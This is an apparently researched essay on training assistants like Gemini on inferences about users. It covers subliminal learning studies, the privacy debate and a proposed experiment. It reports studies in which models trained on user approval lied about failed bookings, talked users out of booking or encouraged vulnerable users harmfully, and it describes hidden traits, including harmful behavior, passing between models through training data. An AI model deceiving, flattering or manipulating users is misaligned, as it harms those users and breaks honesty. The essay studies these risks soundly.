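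Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity largely missed the problem. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Mixing in safety data improved the test scores but did little to stop the behavior, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. When another model filtered out harmful answers before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of booking.

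All the users were simulated, and they gave whatever ratings their instructions called for. Williams and colleagues reply that the result requires only a small minority of real users to reward bad answers, which is hard to dispute. It is less clear that companies train on raw approval this way. Woodward doesn't explain whether users' thumbs-down ratings of Gemini become a training signal. If they do, the ratings would discourage clumsy profiling, at least where users notice it.

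Ordinary preference data also seems to push models toward flattery less than critics often assume. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of people's choices between answers. People more often chose the more agreeable answer, by a margin of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, but the margin was often largest when the user was right.

The researchers then trained a small Llama model using an AI judge instead of human raters, and told the judge to favor values such as supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the judge favored the opposite values. The gap is modest, given that the researchers had picked 20 values likely to produce a difference.

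### What a biased writer of inferences could pass on

If an earlier Gemini writes the inferences and a later one trains on them, the later model can learn the earlier one's mistakes, such as assuming that every parent at a golf course plays golf. A reviewer could find those mistakes by reading the records, but research on *subliminal learning* suggests that a model can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the text.

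Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that they told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student then named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. The teacher and student were copies of the same model, and Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started from different weights. Their explanation is that copies respond to training in the same way, so training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves the rest of its weights toward the teacher's, including those behind the preference for owls.

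Gisler and colleagues tested paraphrases, which are closer to summaries. They had animal-loving copies of GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, and discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Fine-tuning a student model on a dolphin-loving copy's paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 points, compared with fine-tuning on a neutral copy's paraphrases. The rise was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and too small to distinguish from chance for owls. The dolphin effect was almost as strong when the sentences insulted dolphins. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for tigers, using paraphrases by an open Llama model.

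Researchers disagree about how far this effect extends beyond the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually faded when the student model's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

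*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find the effect after training all the weights of a small model, and found that the shared starting point helps greatly but isn't essential. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, with a median gain of 35.3 points. That fell to 19% of students, with a median gain of 0.8 points, when the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of training data. Ordinary prose may transmit biases between unrelated models more than numbers do. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment in which a dataset of concise answers passed biases between model families, and no defense the researchers tried could reliably detect them.

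Suppose an assistant tends to assume that people with certain surnames are short of money. A company could delete every statement about income from the training records, and a new model built from the same base might still learn the assumption from the assistant's summaries of dentist appointments. Having the biased assistant rewrite the records for privacy wouldn't help, because its rewrites could carry the bias too. A model from another family would be a safer rewriter, and testing a model for bias may reveal more than inspecting the text it wrote.

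This is still an extrapolation from experiments on favorite animals. Cloud and colleagues also passed on broadly harmful behavior through numbers, so the effect isn't limited to harmless quirks, but they didn't test assumptions about people.

### The case for a better picture of the user

A supporter of this kind of training can point out that an assistant has to know something about people to help them. Woodward's Gemini used a family's past trips and interests to plan their spring break, skipping the tourist traps and suggesting an overnight train and board games. An assistant that couldn't tell a clinic appointment from a newsletter would serve Joan badly.

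Inaccurate inferences also harm users. One man in Chen and colleagues' study kept getting suggestions for dresses because the model took him for a woman. He wanted the model to guess correctly, not to stop guessing. The study also found that models make less accurate inferences about women than about men, and more training on real people might narrow that gap. Similarly, countering the attack on personalized assistants by reducing how much stored information affects their choices can remove useful personalization.

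Training could also teach discretion, if the records show a model reading about blood pressure and answering only the question about dates.

The supporter's strongest point is that models can already infer private traits from public posts and, according to *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), even from the ads a person sees. A stalker who already has access to a good model gains little from one that is slightly better at inferring traits, and nobody has shown that training on inferences produces even that improvement.

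This is a good reply to the claim that Google is creating a power that didn't exist. It works less well for calendars, receipts and photo libraries. Public training text includes millions of posts by people complaining about their commute, but far fewer inboxes in which a sweatshirt receipt and a repeating calendar entry belong to the same family. Practice on private records could make the most difference there. Also, Gemini can help Joan today by drawing an inference, without Google training a model on it.

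### An experiment that would measure the effect

The missing evidence isn't especially hard to get. A developer could train four copies of one model:

| | Trained only to imitate the records | Also rewarded for simulated users' approval |
|---|---|---|
| Records without inferences | A | B |
| Records with inferences | C | D |

All four should train on the same requests and answers, in the same order. In the records for A and B, a neutral note of the same length, such as a restatement of the appointment date, replaces each inference. Gisler and colleagues used a similar comparison to separate the teacher's preference from the side effects of paraphrasing. The developer would then:

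1. **Recruit strangers.** Volunteers who contributed nothing to the training records let the models read some of their data and state their own traits. A model that did well only on contributors might simply have memorized them.
2. **Ask directly.** Each model guesses the strangers' traits and says how sure it is. A classifier that sees only the wording makes the same guesses, to show how much the text gives away.
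3. **Make ordinary requests.** The models help the strangers book hotels or plan meals, and a separate reader tries to guess their traits from the replies.
4. **Look for exploitation.** The models advise new simulated users, 2% of whom would reward harmful encouragement, and the developer counts how often each model gives it to them.

If C guesses strangers' traits better than A, training on inferences has improved profiling. If C guesses about as well but reveals less in ordinary replies, Google can fairly say that the training taught discretion. The test for exploitation needs all four models, because the question is whether inferences make rewards for approval more dangerous:

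extra harm = (D − B) − (C − A)

If A and C each encourage 1% of vulnerable users, B encourages 4% and D encourages 10%, the extra harm is (10 − 4) − (1 − 1) = 6 percentage points.

Testing whether C guesses better than A would take a manageable number of people. Suppose C's accuracy on one trait is 3 points higher than A's, and that for 15% of the strangers, exactly one of the two models guesses correctly. About 1,300 volunteers would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The developer should also repeat the training several times, since two runs on identical data can differ by chance. It should also try inferences written by a model from another family, in case a hidden trait of the model that wrote the original inferences explains the result.

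Google could run this with its real pipeline. Outsiders could run a cheaper version on an open model with invented inboxes, but they would have to deal with the problem Garg found in the invented conversations, since anyone asked to write a kidney patient's inbox is likely to mention kidneys.
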